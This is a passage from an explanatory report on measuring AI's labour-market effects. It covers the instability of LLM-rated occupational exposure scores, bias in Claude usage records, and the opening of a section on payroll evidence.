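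The method fails if the surveys cover only one side of the trial. Rambachan and colleagues could not apply it to the payment cards, because they had hidden the outcomes of every early recipient. It can also fail if the surveys come from somewhere else. With one model for both groups and a yes-or-no outcome, it then gives

κ × (true effect) + (1 − κ) × (difference between the groups elsewhere)

where κ is the gap in average predictions between places with and without the outcome. In the village example κ is 0.36. If the programme reduced poverty by 10 points in the trial, but villages with and without it are equally poor elsewhere, the answer is 0.36 × 10 + 0.64 × 0 = 3.6. The correction has achieved nothing. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) develops versions for cases where surveyed and unsurveyed places have a different mix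 of traces. They would not solve this problem, because the chance that a dim village is poor has changed as well.

When researchers survey a random sample from both the treatment and control groups, prediction-powered inference is unbiased. In simulations with such a sample, Rambachan and colleagues' method gave standard errors up to 40% smaller than prediction-powered inference did, because it also uses the outside data. That gain in precision depends on the assumption of measurement stability.

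### A programme that pays for roofs

Roofing material is one of the signs of poverty visible in satellite images. Suppose a programme pays for new metal roofs without raising anyone's income, and the numbers match those for lights under the electrification scheme in the first section. The share of villages with metal roofs rises from 20% to 50% among poor villages and from 50% to 65% overall. Dividing the 15-point overall rise by 0.6 gives an estimated 25-point fall in poverty, although poverty has not changed.

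Correcting for attenuation makes the mistake worse, because the two-step method shrinks false effects as well as true ones and the correction enlarges both. Without the correction, the two-step method would produce a false fall of 9 points.

| Method | Programme that cuts poverty by 10 points | Programme that only replaces roofs |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step method | 3.6 | 9 |
| Combined samples, assuming no direct effect on the image | 10 | 25 |
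| Combined samples, with outside data from villages that had the programme | 10 | 0 |
| Prediction-powered inference, with random surveys on both sides of the trial | 10 | 0 |

The relevance test would not catch the error, because roofs do distinguish poor villages from others. The overidentification test might catch it if the researchers compared a score based on roofs, which would show a large change, with one based on night lights, which would show none. A cash grant could cause a smaller error of the same kind if families spent most of it on their houses.

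Researchers can also calculate how large a direct effect would have to be to account for an entire result. If the estimate based on roofs is a 10-point fall in poverty, the programme must have raised the share of villages with new roofs by 0.1 × 0.6 = 6 points. Giving new roofs to 6 in every 100 villages, without reducing poverty in any of them, would produce the same estimate.

The researchers can fix the problem by surveying villages that have already had the programme, even if no lottery chose them. They can then write a new conversion, as the analyst did after electrification, which correctly shows no change in poverty. This works only if roof programmes change villages in the same way in both places. The new conversion is also less precise than the old one, as happened with lights. If roofs had become as common in poor villages as in the others, the researchers would have to interview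 families in the trial itself.

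## Scores of how exposed each occupation is to AI

Economists have rated what AI could do in each occupation, and much of the research on AI and jobs now relies on these exposure scores. AI models produce many of the ratings. Researchers can measure the error in proxies based on satellite maps or phone records by interviewing some households, but nobody can yet check exposure scores against the changes AI will make to jobs over the next few years.

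### From tasks to a score

Most scores start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in about 900 occupations. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), a team led from OpenAI, wrote the most widely copied rubric for rating those tasks in *GPTs are GPTs*. It asks whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. Each task gets one of four labels:

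- E0: no
- E1: yes, using the model alone
- E2: yes, but only with extra software built on top of the model
- E3: yes, but only if the model can also work with images

The usual score gives E1 tasks full credit and E2 and E3 tasks half credit:

exposure = share of tasks rated E1 + ½ × share rated E2 or E3

An occupation with one E1 task, two E2 tasks and one E0 task, all equally important, scores 0.25 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.5.

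Human annotators and OpenAI's GPT-4 both applied the rubric. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that an LLM alone could speed up about 15% of US work tasks in this way, and that added software would raise the share to between 47% and 56%. The best-known result is that 80% of American workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% have at least half.

Two other well-known scores use different evidence. The AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE) of Felten, Raj and Seamans rates abilities instead of tasks. Members of the public judged how closely each of about ten AI applications, such as image recognition, relates to human abilities. The index then combines these judgements according to the abilities each occupation needs. Michael Webb's score measures how much the text of AI patents overlaps with O\*NET task descriptions, so an occupation scores highly if inventors have been patenting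 AI that does similar tasks. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) notes that neither the LLM ratings nor the AIOE measures whether any employer has used AI or cut a job.

### When a different model does the rating

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the same rubric and tasks to three newer models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5). Average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, a 3.6-fold difference. According to a summary in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), the models agreed on only 57 to 73% of the labels. Scores for individual occupations varied even more. The Financial Times reports in *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* that economists are 10% exposed by GPT-4's ratings, just over 50% by GPT-5's and 80% by Claude's.

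Newer models may give higher ratings because their training data describe more capable AI, but this can't explain the whole gap, since Gemini 2.5, also a 2025 model, gave the lowest ratings of the three. Some of the gap comes from different readings of the question. Claude rated chief executives and factory supervisors as highly exposed, apparently because it judged that AI tools can manage people, while Gemini rated the same jobs as barely exposed. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models disagreed most about supervisors and jobs that mix mental and physical work, and that ratings of purely physical or purely linguistic work were stable.

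These differences carried over into estimates of AI's effect on employment. In data on individual workers, the size of the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold depending on which model had rated the tasks. In data on US counties, one model's ratings gave a significant negative effect and another's gave a positive effect indistinguishable from zero. The second result provides no evidence of job losses, but press coverage has sometimes wrongly described it as evidence of job gains.

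The change of sign means that the models disagree about how occupations compare with one another, not only about the average rating. If one model's scores were double another's, the estimated effect of each point of exposure would halve, but its sign would stay the same. Yin said in Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* that the models' rankings "barely correlate with each other".

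The 14 to 51% range is the average exposure of an occupation, but people have changed its meaning when repeating it. The Financial Times calls it the share of jobs at risk, and Yin, in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), calls it the share of occupations with high direct exposure. Northwestern University gives a different range for high-risk occupations, from 3% to 51%.

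### Stable ranks and unstable levels

A British study, *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026), found much closer agreement on rankings. The researchers asked nine models from three companies to rate 44 general work activities, such as reading long documents or using physical strength, in each of 25 occupational groups. They weighted the ratings by how important workers had said each activity was in their own jobs. The correlation between any two models' rankings was between 0.74 and 0.92.

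The wording of the question probably explains part of the contrast with Yin and colleagues. Henseke and colleagues asked for the probability of each of the four labels instead of a single label for each activity, and lowered the required time saving from 50% to 25%. When they gave one model the original single-label rubric, its ratings agreed with its own earlier ones at only 0.57, lower than the agreement between any two different models using the new wording. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* also found close agreement between models. It asks whether AI could learn each task through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and two other models' occupation scores correlated at about 0.97 with those of its main model.

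The British study found far less agreement on levels. One model scored under 0.1% of British jobs above 0.5, while another scored 38% above it. Average scores ranged only from 0.29 to 0.46, but a modest change in the average can move many jobs across a fixed threshold. Raising the chosen time saving from 25% back to 50% had a similar effect. It cut the share of jobs above 0.5 from 29% to 4% but hardly changed the order of jobs.

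Henseke and colleagues also measured which changes to the rating process alter the ranking most. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, apart from any constant difference in level.

| What changed between ratings | Consistency of the ranking |
|---|---|
| Nothing but chance (same model, same prompt) | 0.89 to 0.96 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.85 |
| Version of the model, within OpenAI | 0.84 |
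| Version of the model, within Google | 0.75 |
| Company | 0.76 |

Upgrading to a company's next model can change the ranking of occupations as much as switching to a competitor's model. A researcher who gets nearly the same answer from five runs of one model has learned little about how much the answer depends on the model.

Averaging all nine models raised reliability from 0.75 to 0.96. But a rating has several parts:

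rating = true exposure + error shared by all models + error specific to one model + random error

Averaging shrinks the last two terms but not the shared error. All nine models were probably trained on the same newspaper articles and policy reports about which jobs AI threatens. If those are wrong, the models could agree closely and still be wrong, and adding more models would not reveal the error.

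### Carrying the disagreement into an estimate

Most studies choose one set of scores and report a margin of error as if the scores were exact. Henseke and colleagues instead ran every analysis nine times, once with each model's ratings, and reported all nine results. To summarise them, they averaged the estimates and used a formula from research on missing data:

total variance = average sampling variance + (1 + 1/9) × variance between the nine estimates

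The second term widens the margin of error when the models lead to different conclusions. It accounts only for disagreement among these nine hand-picked models, so the interval has no guaranteed coverage for models outside the panel.

The choice of model mattered much more in one analysis than in another. In the analysis of the pay gap between more and less exposed occupations, all nine models gave similar results, and disagreement between models made up about 5% of the total variance. In the analysis of online job adverts, which controlled for remote work, disagreement between models made up 98%. Seven models gave a significant positive association between exposure and adverts, and two gave a small negative one. Exposure and remote work have a correlation of 0.82 across occupations, so controlling for remote work leaves mainly the differences in exposure on which the models disagree. A researcher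 using only one model could have reported a precise positive association without knowing that another model would give a small negative one.

### Testing scores against reported AI use

The British survey also asked workers whether they used AI software, which allowed a direct test of the index. When one worker who uses AI and one who does not are picked at random, the AI user has the higher exposure score about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Between late 2023 and the first half of 2024, reported use rose from 31% to 47% in the fifth of jobs that the index ranked most exposed and did not rise in the least exposed fifth.

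Part of this pattern reflects computer work in general. Within the same broad occupational group, a worker at the 75th percentile of exposure was about 23 percentage points more likely to report using AI than one at the 25th. The gap fell to 15 points after the researchers accounted for workers' use of other workplace technology. It also fell to 15 when they instead accounted for nine earlier exposure scores, so the new index adds some information beyond the earlier ones. The new index had no significant link with the use of automated machinery, as expected for a measure of exposure to LLMs.

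However, news coverage may also affect how workers answer surveys about AI use. Someone who has heard that AI is transforming problem-solving may describe their software as AI, while a colleague with an AI grammar checker may not think to mention it. If the models learned from the same coverage, scores and survey answers could agree for reasons unrelated to actual use, and Henseke and colleagues could not rule this out. Their list of activities also covers only about a third of working time, and the index assumes that the rest is similar. Even if the index matched AI use perfectly, that would not show that it predicts job loss, because a worker who uses AI may keep the job, lose it or get a raise.

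### AI exposure or desk work

*Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) compares the three best-known scores with simple measures of how much cognitive and manual ability each of 773 occupations requires.

| Correlation with | LLM ratings (Eloundou and colleagues) | AIOE | Patent score (Webb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Manual ability | −0.83 | −0.91 | not given |
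| AIOE | 0.86 | – | 0.03 |

The manual measure alone accounts for 83% of the variation in the AIOE (0.91²). Better-paid occupations score higher on both the LLM ratings and the AIOE, but among equally cognitive occupations, the better-paid ones score lower. Rai concludes that both scores largely measure how cognitive a job is.

Language models work with text, so accurate exposure scores should be higher for office jobs than for bricklaying. This causes a problem when someone uses the scores to detect an effect of AI, because anything else that affects office jobs, such as remote work or a slump in the technology industry, will look like an effect of AI too.

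Agreement between exposure scores is weaker evidence than it looks. The LLM ratings and the AIOE both draw on O\*NET, so they can share its errors. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) builds a corrected score from five sources and finds that it correlates at 0.96 with LLM ratings but at only 0.07 with Webb's score. But a combined score will tend to resemble the sources that agree with each other, whether or not they are right. Webb's score may measure something the others miss, or it may not measure exposure at all. Rai notes that nobody has tested the validity of Webb's score.

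Exposure scores may get much of their accuracy from separating work that AI might plausibly do from work that it can't, just as satellite maps got much of theirs from telling towns from countryside. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) tested this by comparing GPT-4's original exposure ratings with records of the tasks for which people use Claude. Given one task with recorded use and one without, the ratings put them in the right order about 77% of the time. Among tasks that GPT-4 had already rated as exposed, the figure was 54%, barely better than chance. Even the 77% is too high, because the usage measure counts a task only if GPT-4 had rated it as exposed.

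### Credit for software that nobody has built

Mouchel and colleagues published an index in November 2026 to test how much the design of a score affects its results. Seven openly available AI models rated 18,796 combinations of task and occupation. In one version, the models worked from the task description alone. In another, they also received relevant news and research passages and facts about working conditions, and had to split each task into steps and identify the one that takes up most of the time. The researchers then made a second version of each that gave more weight to models whose ratings matched recorded use of Claude.

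The new models labeled tasks as directly exposed (E1) at least as often as GPT-4 had, with one exception. The large difference was in tasks that would need extra software or image capabilities. GPT-4 had put 41% of tasks in these categories, while the new models put between 12% and 24% there when given the additional context. The half credit for such tasks is a convention, so Mouchel and colleagues used other values to recalculate how many American workers are in occupations scoring above 0.5.

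| Credit for E2 and E3 tasks | GPT-4 ratings from 2023 (millions of workers) | New ratings with context (millions) | New ratings with context, fitted to Claude use (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| A quarter | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Three quarters | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The first column uses the same ratings throughout, yet the share of workers counted as exposed ranges from about 4% to 57%. The four-task occupation described earlier would score 0.25 with no credit and 0.75 with full credit, so its workers could count as exposed or not even if their work stayed the same. The amount of credit also affects whether more or fewer workers count as exposed under the new index than under the old one.

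Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the choice of weight. They are right about how much weight a government should put on software that may arrive later, but data can help show which weight best matches current behaviour. In the British survey, a weight of about a third best fitted reported AI use for most models, though the estimates were too imprecise to reject a half in six of nine cases.

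Other choices matter nearly as much. In the version not fitted to Claude use, giving the models the additional context cut the number of exposed workers from 69 million to 39 million at half credit. The added context mainly lowered the scores and did not consistently improve the ranking of tasks. In the version fitted to Claude use, the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 under GPT-4's ratings to 0.21, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. The share of the lowest-paid fifth of workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 fell from 4.7% to 0.5%, and the share of the highest-paid fifth rose from 34% to 38%. A retraining scheme that used the new index would therefore direct more of its money to well-paid workers. The index's weaknesses include a lack of human checks on the labels and a reliance on fairly small models to judge what much larger ones can do.

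### Old scores and foreign jobs

Researchers still use the 2023 ratings, which describe what GPT-4 could do early that year. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), an earlier paper by the team behind the open index, argues that the validity of such scores "decays rapidly". Lund and colleagues point to the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects. The best agent completed 2.5% of them acceptably when the test appeared in October 2025. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

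The rubric is poor at measuring further AI progress because a task gets full credit once AI can halve the time it takes. The score does not rise if a later system does the whole task unaided. The meaning of the labels can also change. Mouchel and colleagues' rubric describes a chatbot that can browse the web and operate office software, abilities that would have required extra software in 2023. Some tasks could therefore move from E2 to E1 because the definition of a standalone system has changed.

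Rating the tasks again with a newer model does not solve the problem, because a change in the score could come from better AI or from a different rater. In the British study, average exposure was 0.40 when older Google models did the rating and 0.29 when newer ones did, even though AI had improved greatly in between. A cleaner method would be to have the same model rate every task twice, once for a 2023 system and once for a current one.

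The scores also describe American jobs. To use them elsewhere, researchers must match US occupation codes to local ones. Lund and colleagues report that Humlum and Vestergaard, studying chatbots in Denmark, could include only occupations with a clean match. In a British study, Serôdio had to assume that jobs with matching codes were equivalent. O\*NET also has no separate category for the data workers, many of them in poorer countries, who label the examples AI systems learn from.

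Rating local job descriptions avoids the matching, but raters still disagree. In *Large Language Models at Work in China's Labor Market* (2023), human experts gave aircraft and marine technicians a score of 0.37, while the Chinese model GLM gave them 0.62 and GPT-4 gave them 0.09. Here too, rankings carry over to new data better than levels do. Henseke and colleagues applied their method to an international survey of adults that uses different questions. The resulting ranking of occupation and industry groups correlated at 0.94 with the British one, but average exposure was higher.

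### How governments use the scores

The OECD, the International Monetary Fund, the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the World Economic Forum all rely on task-based exposure measures, according to Mouchel and colleagues. The ILO publishes its own global index, which Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) describe in *Generative AI and Jobs*. California's employment department helped create a tracker that compares unemployment claims among workers with different levels of AI exposure. Its creators warn that the patterns may reflect other economic forces, according to Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers*.

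Documents that reuse the scores often omit warnings of this kind. Eloundou and colleagues wrote that if tasks describe most work poorly, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". Lund and colleagues traced later studies that use the 2023 scores and found that these studies do not always include such limitations. One 2026 study of career paths, by Heck and colleagues, draws on the scores only through two other papers.

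The choice of index can also change which workers appear to need help. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a research brief, notes that older automation measures pointed to low-paid workers in routine jobs, while recent AI measures point to analysts, administrators and managers. Exposure is also an imperfect measure of need. Lund and colleagues cite work by Manning and colleagues, which found that people in exposed occupations tend to have more savings and more transferable skills, although some groups are highly exposed and have little ability to adapt.

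Yin criticises the scores but still considers them useful indicators of where AI's capabilities are advancing fastest, and recommends reporting a range from several models. Eloundou and colleagues offered theirs as estimates of technical potential, not forecasts of job loss. The rankings are fairly dependable for broad comparisons. In the British index, all nine models ranked professional and clerical jobs far above manual ones and kept the three least exposed occupations in the bottom eight of 78. Rankings for media professionals varied more, from 1st to 15th. A labour ministry could reasonably use these rankings to choose which occupations to survey first, but it should not give one office job more training money than another because of a slightly higher score.

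## Records of what people do with AI products

AI companies keep logs of what people ask their products to do. Since 2025, economists have used these logs to check or replace exposure ratings, which are judgements about whether AI could help with a task. The logs are evidence that people actually used AI for a task, but each company's logs cover only its own customers, whose jobs differ from those of the workforce as a whole.

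### Sorting conversations into tasks

The main public source is the Anthropic Economic Index, which covers use of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Software matches each anonymized conversation to the closest task description in O\*NET, so a request to fix a web page might count as a web developer's task. The index reports each occupation's share of all conversations. Data from August 2025 onwards are split into consumer use, through Anthropic's own apps, and enterprise use, in which companies connect their software directly to Claude.

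*Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) describes similar work at two other companies. Microsoft researchers used about 200,000 conversations with the Copilot assistant to give each occupation an AI applicability score between 0 and 1. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT gives results for only five broad groups of occupations.

Matching conversations to tasks also causes errors. Bick, Blandin and colleagues, cited by Yin and Ogut, compared chat logs with a survey of workers. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were matched to a single task, editing written materials or documents, although only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that include it. In chat-based data, the top 5% of tasks accounted for 57% of AI use, compared with 19% in the survey.

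### Observed exposure

Two Anthropic economists, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combined these records with the 2023 exposure ratings in a measure they call observed exposure. Mouchel and colleagues set out the formula. A task scores zero unless GPT-4 had rated it as at least partly exposed and it appears at least 100 times in work-related use of Claude. A task that passes both tests scores 1 if people fully automate it, 0.5 if Claude only assists them, and something in between if they do both. An occupation's score is the average for its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each:

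observed exposure = Σ (share of working time × task score)

If workers spend 40% of their time on a fully automated task, 20% on one where Claude assists, and the rest on tasks with little recorded use, the score is 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The measure looked like an advance because it separated what AI could do from what people used it for. In computer and mathematical jobs, 94% of the work was exposed according to the ratings alone, but observed exposure was 33%. Observed exposure was 75% for computer programmers and zero for 30% of all workers, including cooks and bartenders. Fortune (2026) presented the result as a map of the jobs AI "is actively performing", though the usage data came only from Claude.

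Observed exposure also agreed better with official forecasts. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 0.6 percentage points less job growth between 2024 and 2034 for every 10 points of observed exposure, whereas the ratings alone had no such link. But Massenkoff and McCrory note that these forecasts have added little to a simple extrapolation of past trends, so agreeing with them is weak evidence that a score predicts job losses.

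The study also found no significant rise in unemployment since late 2022 among the most exposed quarter of workers, compared with workers who had an exposure score of zero. The comparison could detect a gap of about one percentage point. Hiring of people aged 22 to 25 into exposed jobs appeared to fall by 14%, but the drop was barely statistically significant.

AI may still affect a job that scores zero. Mouchel and colleagues note that workers may use another model or a specialised product, and only 7.6% of the tasks they matched to the Claude data scored above zero. If AI had raised unemployment by two percentage points among the most exposed workers and by one point among workers with a score of zero, the measured gap would be one point, which is barely large enough to detect.

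### Claude's users and the workforce

Yin and Ogut compared the February 2026 Claude data with official employment figures. The last two columns below show each group's share of conversations divided by its share of employment, a ratio Yin and Ogut call ψ.

| Occupational group | Share of US employment | Share of consumer conversations | Share of enterprise conversations | ψ, consumer | ψ, enterprise |
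|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% | 51.7% | 9.5 | 15.2 |
| Arts, design and media | 1.4% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Office and administrative support | 11.8% | 9.4% | 17.6% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Transportation | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

They argue that a score based on usage records mixes an occupation's exposure with its presence on the platform:

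measured exposure = ψ × true exposure + error

The error includes random noise and any difference between what people do on the platform and what they do at work. Suppose true exposure is 0.6 for computer jobs and 0.1 for food service. If we ignore the error, the consumer data would give scores of 9.5 × 0.6 = 5.7 for computer jobs and 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.008 for food service. The score for computer jobs would be about 700 times as high, although their true exposure is only six times as high. With enterprise data, the score for computer jobs would rise to 9.1 even though the work was the same.

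Collecting more conversations does not solve this. In a random sample of 1,000 consumer conversations, the 32% share for computer jobs would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. A sample of a million would reduce that to about 0.1 points, but the estimate would still describe Claude's users and would remain far from the 3.4% of the workforce in those jobs.

### How the choice of records changes the estimated effect on jobs

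To see how much this matters, Yin and Ogut used US census survey data from 2015 to 2024, with 13.1 million observations of workers. For each of ten exposure measures, they estimated how employment changed after 2022 in more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. Two of the measures were reweighted to the workforce by dividing each occupation's score by its ψ. The table gives the change in employment, in percentage points, for an increase of one standard deviation in exposure.

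| Exposure measure | All years | Without 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed exposure, as published | −0.139 | −0.003 |
| Observed exposure, reweighted | −0.010 | −0.020 |
| Copilot score | −0.191 | −0.161 |
| Copilot score, reweighted | −0.110 | −0.036 |
| Claude consumer shares, December 2024 | −0.116 | −0.017 |
| Claude consumer shares, February 2026 | −0.222 | −0.162 |
| Observed exposure from consumer use, November 2025 | −0.098 | +0.048 |
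| Observed exposure from enterprise use, November 2025 | +0.041 | −0.047 |
| Observed exposure from consumer use, February 2026 | −0.076 | +0.069 |
| Observed exposure from enterprise use, February 2026 | +0.055 | +0.025 |

Yin and Ogut emphasise the results for all years. Among the eight measures they had not reweighted, the largest estimate was 1.9 times the smallest, and both came from data on consumer use of Claude, 14 months apart. When they rebuilt observed exposure from one type of use at a time, the estimated effect of AI on employment was negative with consumer data and positive with enterprise data. Reweighting shrank the estimate by 93% for observed exposure and by 42% for Copilot.

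The last column casts doubt on some of these findings. Massenkoff and McCrory found that unemployment rose much more during the pandemic among less exposed workers, who are more likely to work in person. As those workers returned to their jobs, unemployment in exposed occupations would have risen relative to the others even if AI had no effect. Leaving out 2020 and 2021 reduces the estimate for observed exposure almost to zero, which leaves almost no effect for reweighting to remove. The difference in sign between consumer and enterprise data reverses for November 2025 and disappears for February 2026.

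That difference was never strong evidence, because none of the enterprise estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero. Enterprise and consumer use also differ in more than their customers, since enterprise records often come from software that calls Claude automatically. The February 2026 enterprise estimate also covers fewer observations, 4.5 million compared with 5.8 million for the consumer estimate.

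The method also requires that employment in more and less exposed occupations followed parallel trends before 2023. Yin and Ogut report in their main text that seven measures passed a test of this, but in their appendix that six of the seven failed.

These problems undermine the estimates of AI's effect, including the 93% reduction, but the warning about choosing a single source still holds, because the estimates differ by far more than 1.9-fold without the pandemic years. The link between exposure and official job forecasts also changes in size and direction depending on the measure used. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure is associated with projected growth that is 0.70 percentage points lower using observed exposure, 0.38 points lower after reweighting, and 1.50 points lower using the Copilot score, but 1.74 points higher using ChatGPT data and 1.67 points higher using workers'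 own reports of using AI.

Massenkoff and McCrory tested their measure, observed exposure, by varying their own assumptions, such as how much more weight to give automation than assistance, and found that the ranking of occupations barely changed. But those tests all used Claude data. Yin and Ogut replaced observed exposure with the Copilot score. Of the occupations that at least one of the two measures placed in its top quarter, only 28% were in the top quarter of both.

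### What reweighting assumes

Observed exposure is not proportional to ψ, so dividing by ψ does not correct it properly. Once a task has appeared 100 times, further conversations do not raise its score. Heavy use by programmers can push more of their tasks past this threshold, but it can't make their score nine times too high, because the maximum is 1. Dividing a score of 0.75 by a ψ of 9.5 reduces it to 0.08, which is far too large a correction. Division also leaves a cook's score of zero unchanged, whatever the ψ.

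For a measure that consists only of conversation shares, Yin and Ogut acknowledge that the correction removes everything except the size of the occupation:

conversation share / ψ = conversation share / (conversation share / employment share) = employment share

The result contains no information about AI.

Reweighting also assumes that the people in an occupation who use Claude resemble those who don't. To match the workforce, each food-service conversation must count about 13 times (8.8 / 0.7). If most of these conversations come from restaurant owners planning menus, reweighting gives the owners more weight and adds no information about dishwashers. The ministry in the first section could safely reuse its village odds because it had chosen villages by brightness alone. But people decide whether to use Claude, probably for reasons that also affect which tasks they bring to it.

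Yin and Ogut therefore treat the original and reweighted estimates as the two ends of a range that should contain the true effect. This holds only if selection within occupations biases the result in the same direction as selection between them, which they say nobody can verify with current data.

Another problem is that the index classifies tasks, not people. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) surveyed Claude users and linked about 9,700 of them to their usage. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. A manager who asks Claude to repair a spreadsheet adds to another occupation's count. Management has 7% of US employment, so managers are over-represented among respondents even though the task counts make management look under-represented. Dividing by ψ would then raise the score for management when it should lower it.

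Computer workers made up about 30% of respondents, close to their share of usage. The survey is not representative even of Claude users, because Anthropic left out people with fewer than five sessions and some types of users may have been more willing to respond.

### Dividing a retraining fund

Yin and Ogut illustrate the policy risk with an imaginary $10 billion retraining fund. If the government divided it in proportion to each occupational group's share of consumer conversations, computer and mathematical workers would receive $3.2 billion and food-service workers $70 million. In total, $3.87 billion would go to occupations with above-median wages in which more than 60% of workers have a degree. Yin and Ogut say a workforce-weighted ranking would not identify these occupations as exposed.

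But the workforce-weighted rule uses only employment shares, so it would give food-service workers $880 million whether or not AI could do any of their work. The 39% therefore measures how far Claude's usage differs from the makeup of the workforce, but not how much money would fail to reach the workers most exposed to AI.

A fairer comparison would multiply the number of workers by their exposure. Using the 2023 ratings, computer jobs get 3.4 × 0.94 = 3.2 and office support jobs get 11.8 × 0.90 = 10.6, so office workers would receive about 3.3 times as much as computer workers. The rule based on consumer conversations would instead give computer workers 3.4 times as much as office workers. The concern about usage data therefore still holds under the fairer comparison, although the ratings also have faults and exposure is an imperfect measure of who needs retraining.

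### Why the records drift

Between December 2024 and February 2026, 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking by Claude use. Over the same period, Anthropic launched Claude Code, a programming tool, changed its prices at least twice and gained many business customers. It also released better models, so the change in rankings reflects a mix of better AI and different customers. Yin and Ogut think the change in customers mattered more, because the rankings moved most around the launch of Claude Code and hardly at all between the last two releases. However, a new model arrived at about the same time as Claude Code, and the gap between those releases was six months instead of three.

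The direction of the drift depends on how researchers use the records. With raw consumer shares, the estimated fall in employment nearly doubled over the period, from 0.116 to 0.222 percentage points. When Yin and Ogut applied their version of the observed-exposure formula to each release, the estimated fall shrank from 0.113 to 0.083 percentage points.

A group's share of conversations can change even if its own use doesn't. Suppose programmers account for 30 of every 100 conversations with Claude and office workers for 10. If programmers double their use and everyone else's stays the same, the total rises to 130 and the office workers' share falls from 10% to 7.7%.

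Observed exposure avoids this problem but has another, because its threshold is a fixed count. It requires 100 uses of a task, which was about 0.0025% of the traffic in the original data. If Anthropic sampled twice as many conversations and kept the same threshold, a task that had appeared 60 times would appear about 120 times and pass the threshold, raising the occupation's score even though no one used AI more.

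Earlier editions used seven-day samples, while the June 2026 edition sampled continuously. Tax-related conversations were eight times as common on April 14, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. The choice of week could therefore have a large effect on how exposed tax preparers appear to be.

Anthropic also acknowledges that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because more sessions are now long tasks that Claude does mostly on its own. The median chat that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human request. A count of messages would therefore fall as people delegated more work.

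The labelling method can drift too. For several new measures in its January report, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude questions about the transcripts, such as how much autonomy the user had given it. A newer model may give different answers about the same conversation, as the AI raters in the previous section did about the same tasks.

### Lost jobs leave no conversations

Imagine a call centre where 100 people each consult Claude ten times a day, producing 1,000 conversations a day. The company then buys an automated system from another AI supplier and dismisses 60 of the staff. Recorded Claude conversations fall to 400 a day, so customer service appears less exposed to AI just as AI eliminates most of the jobs. If the company had built the system on Claude instead, recorded use would probably have risen. But it would also have risen if the company had kept all its staff and used the system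 to answer more customers. The records don't show how many people lost their jobs in either case.

Data on Claude use leave out other AI products, which is a large gap. In a late-2024 survey of people who used AI at work, 73% used ChatGPT and 12% used Claude, with some using both. The enterprise data also exclude companies that reach Claude through another supplier rather than directly through Anthropic.

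Jobs that companies never create are even harder to find in usage records, because a graduate whom a company decides not to hire has no account there and no conversations to classify. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. This fits the hint of slower hiring among young workers, although the companies were all Anthropic customers and the interviews can't show how common the pattern is.

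Massenkoff and McCrory wrote that their approach would not capture every way AI could affect work, and that it could include usage data from other companies. Pooling data would make the approach less dependent on Claude's customers, but it would still leave out people who use no AI product. Yin and Ogut recommend linking usage logs to surveys that represent the whole workforce and record how people spend their working time. Anthropic's linked survey does part of this, but it would need to include non-users and follow respondents when they change or lose jobs before it could show whether heavy AI use in an occupation leads to fewer jobs.

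## Payroll records and layoff announcements as signs of job loss

Payroll records provide a direct count of employees, so they can reveal a fall in hiring that doesn't appear in chatbot logs. In layoff announcements, employers sometimes cite AI as the reason for the cuts. Neither source can establish how many jobs AI has eliminated, because payroll records don't show why a firm hired fewer people, and announcements give only the employer's explanation.

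### Young workers in exposed jobs

The main payroll study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University, 2026), uses records from ADP, the largest US payroll provider. It follows, from January 2021 to June 2026, a fixed set of firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. It sorts occupations into fifths by GPT-4's 2023 ratings of their exposure to AI and tracks employment in each fifth by age.

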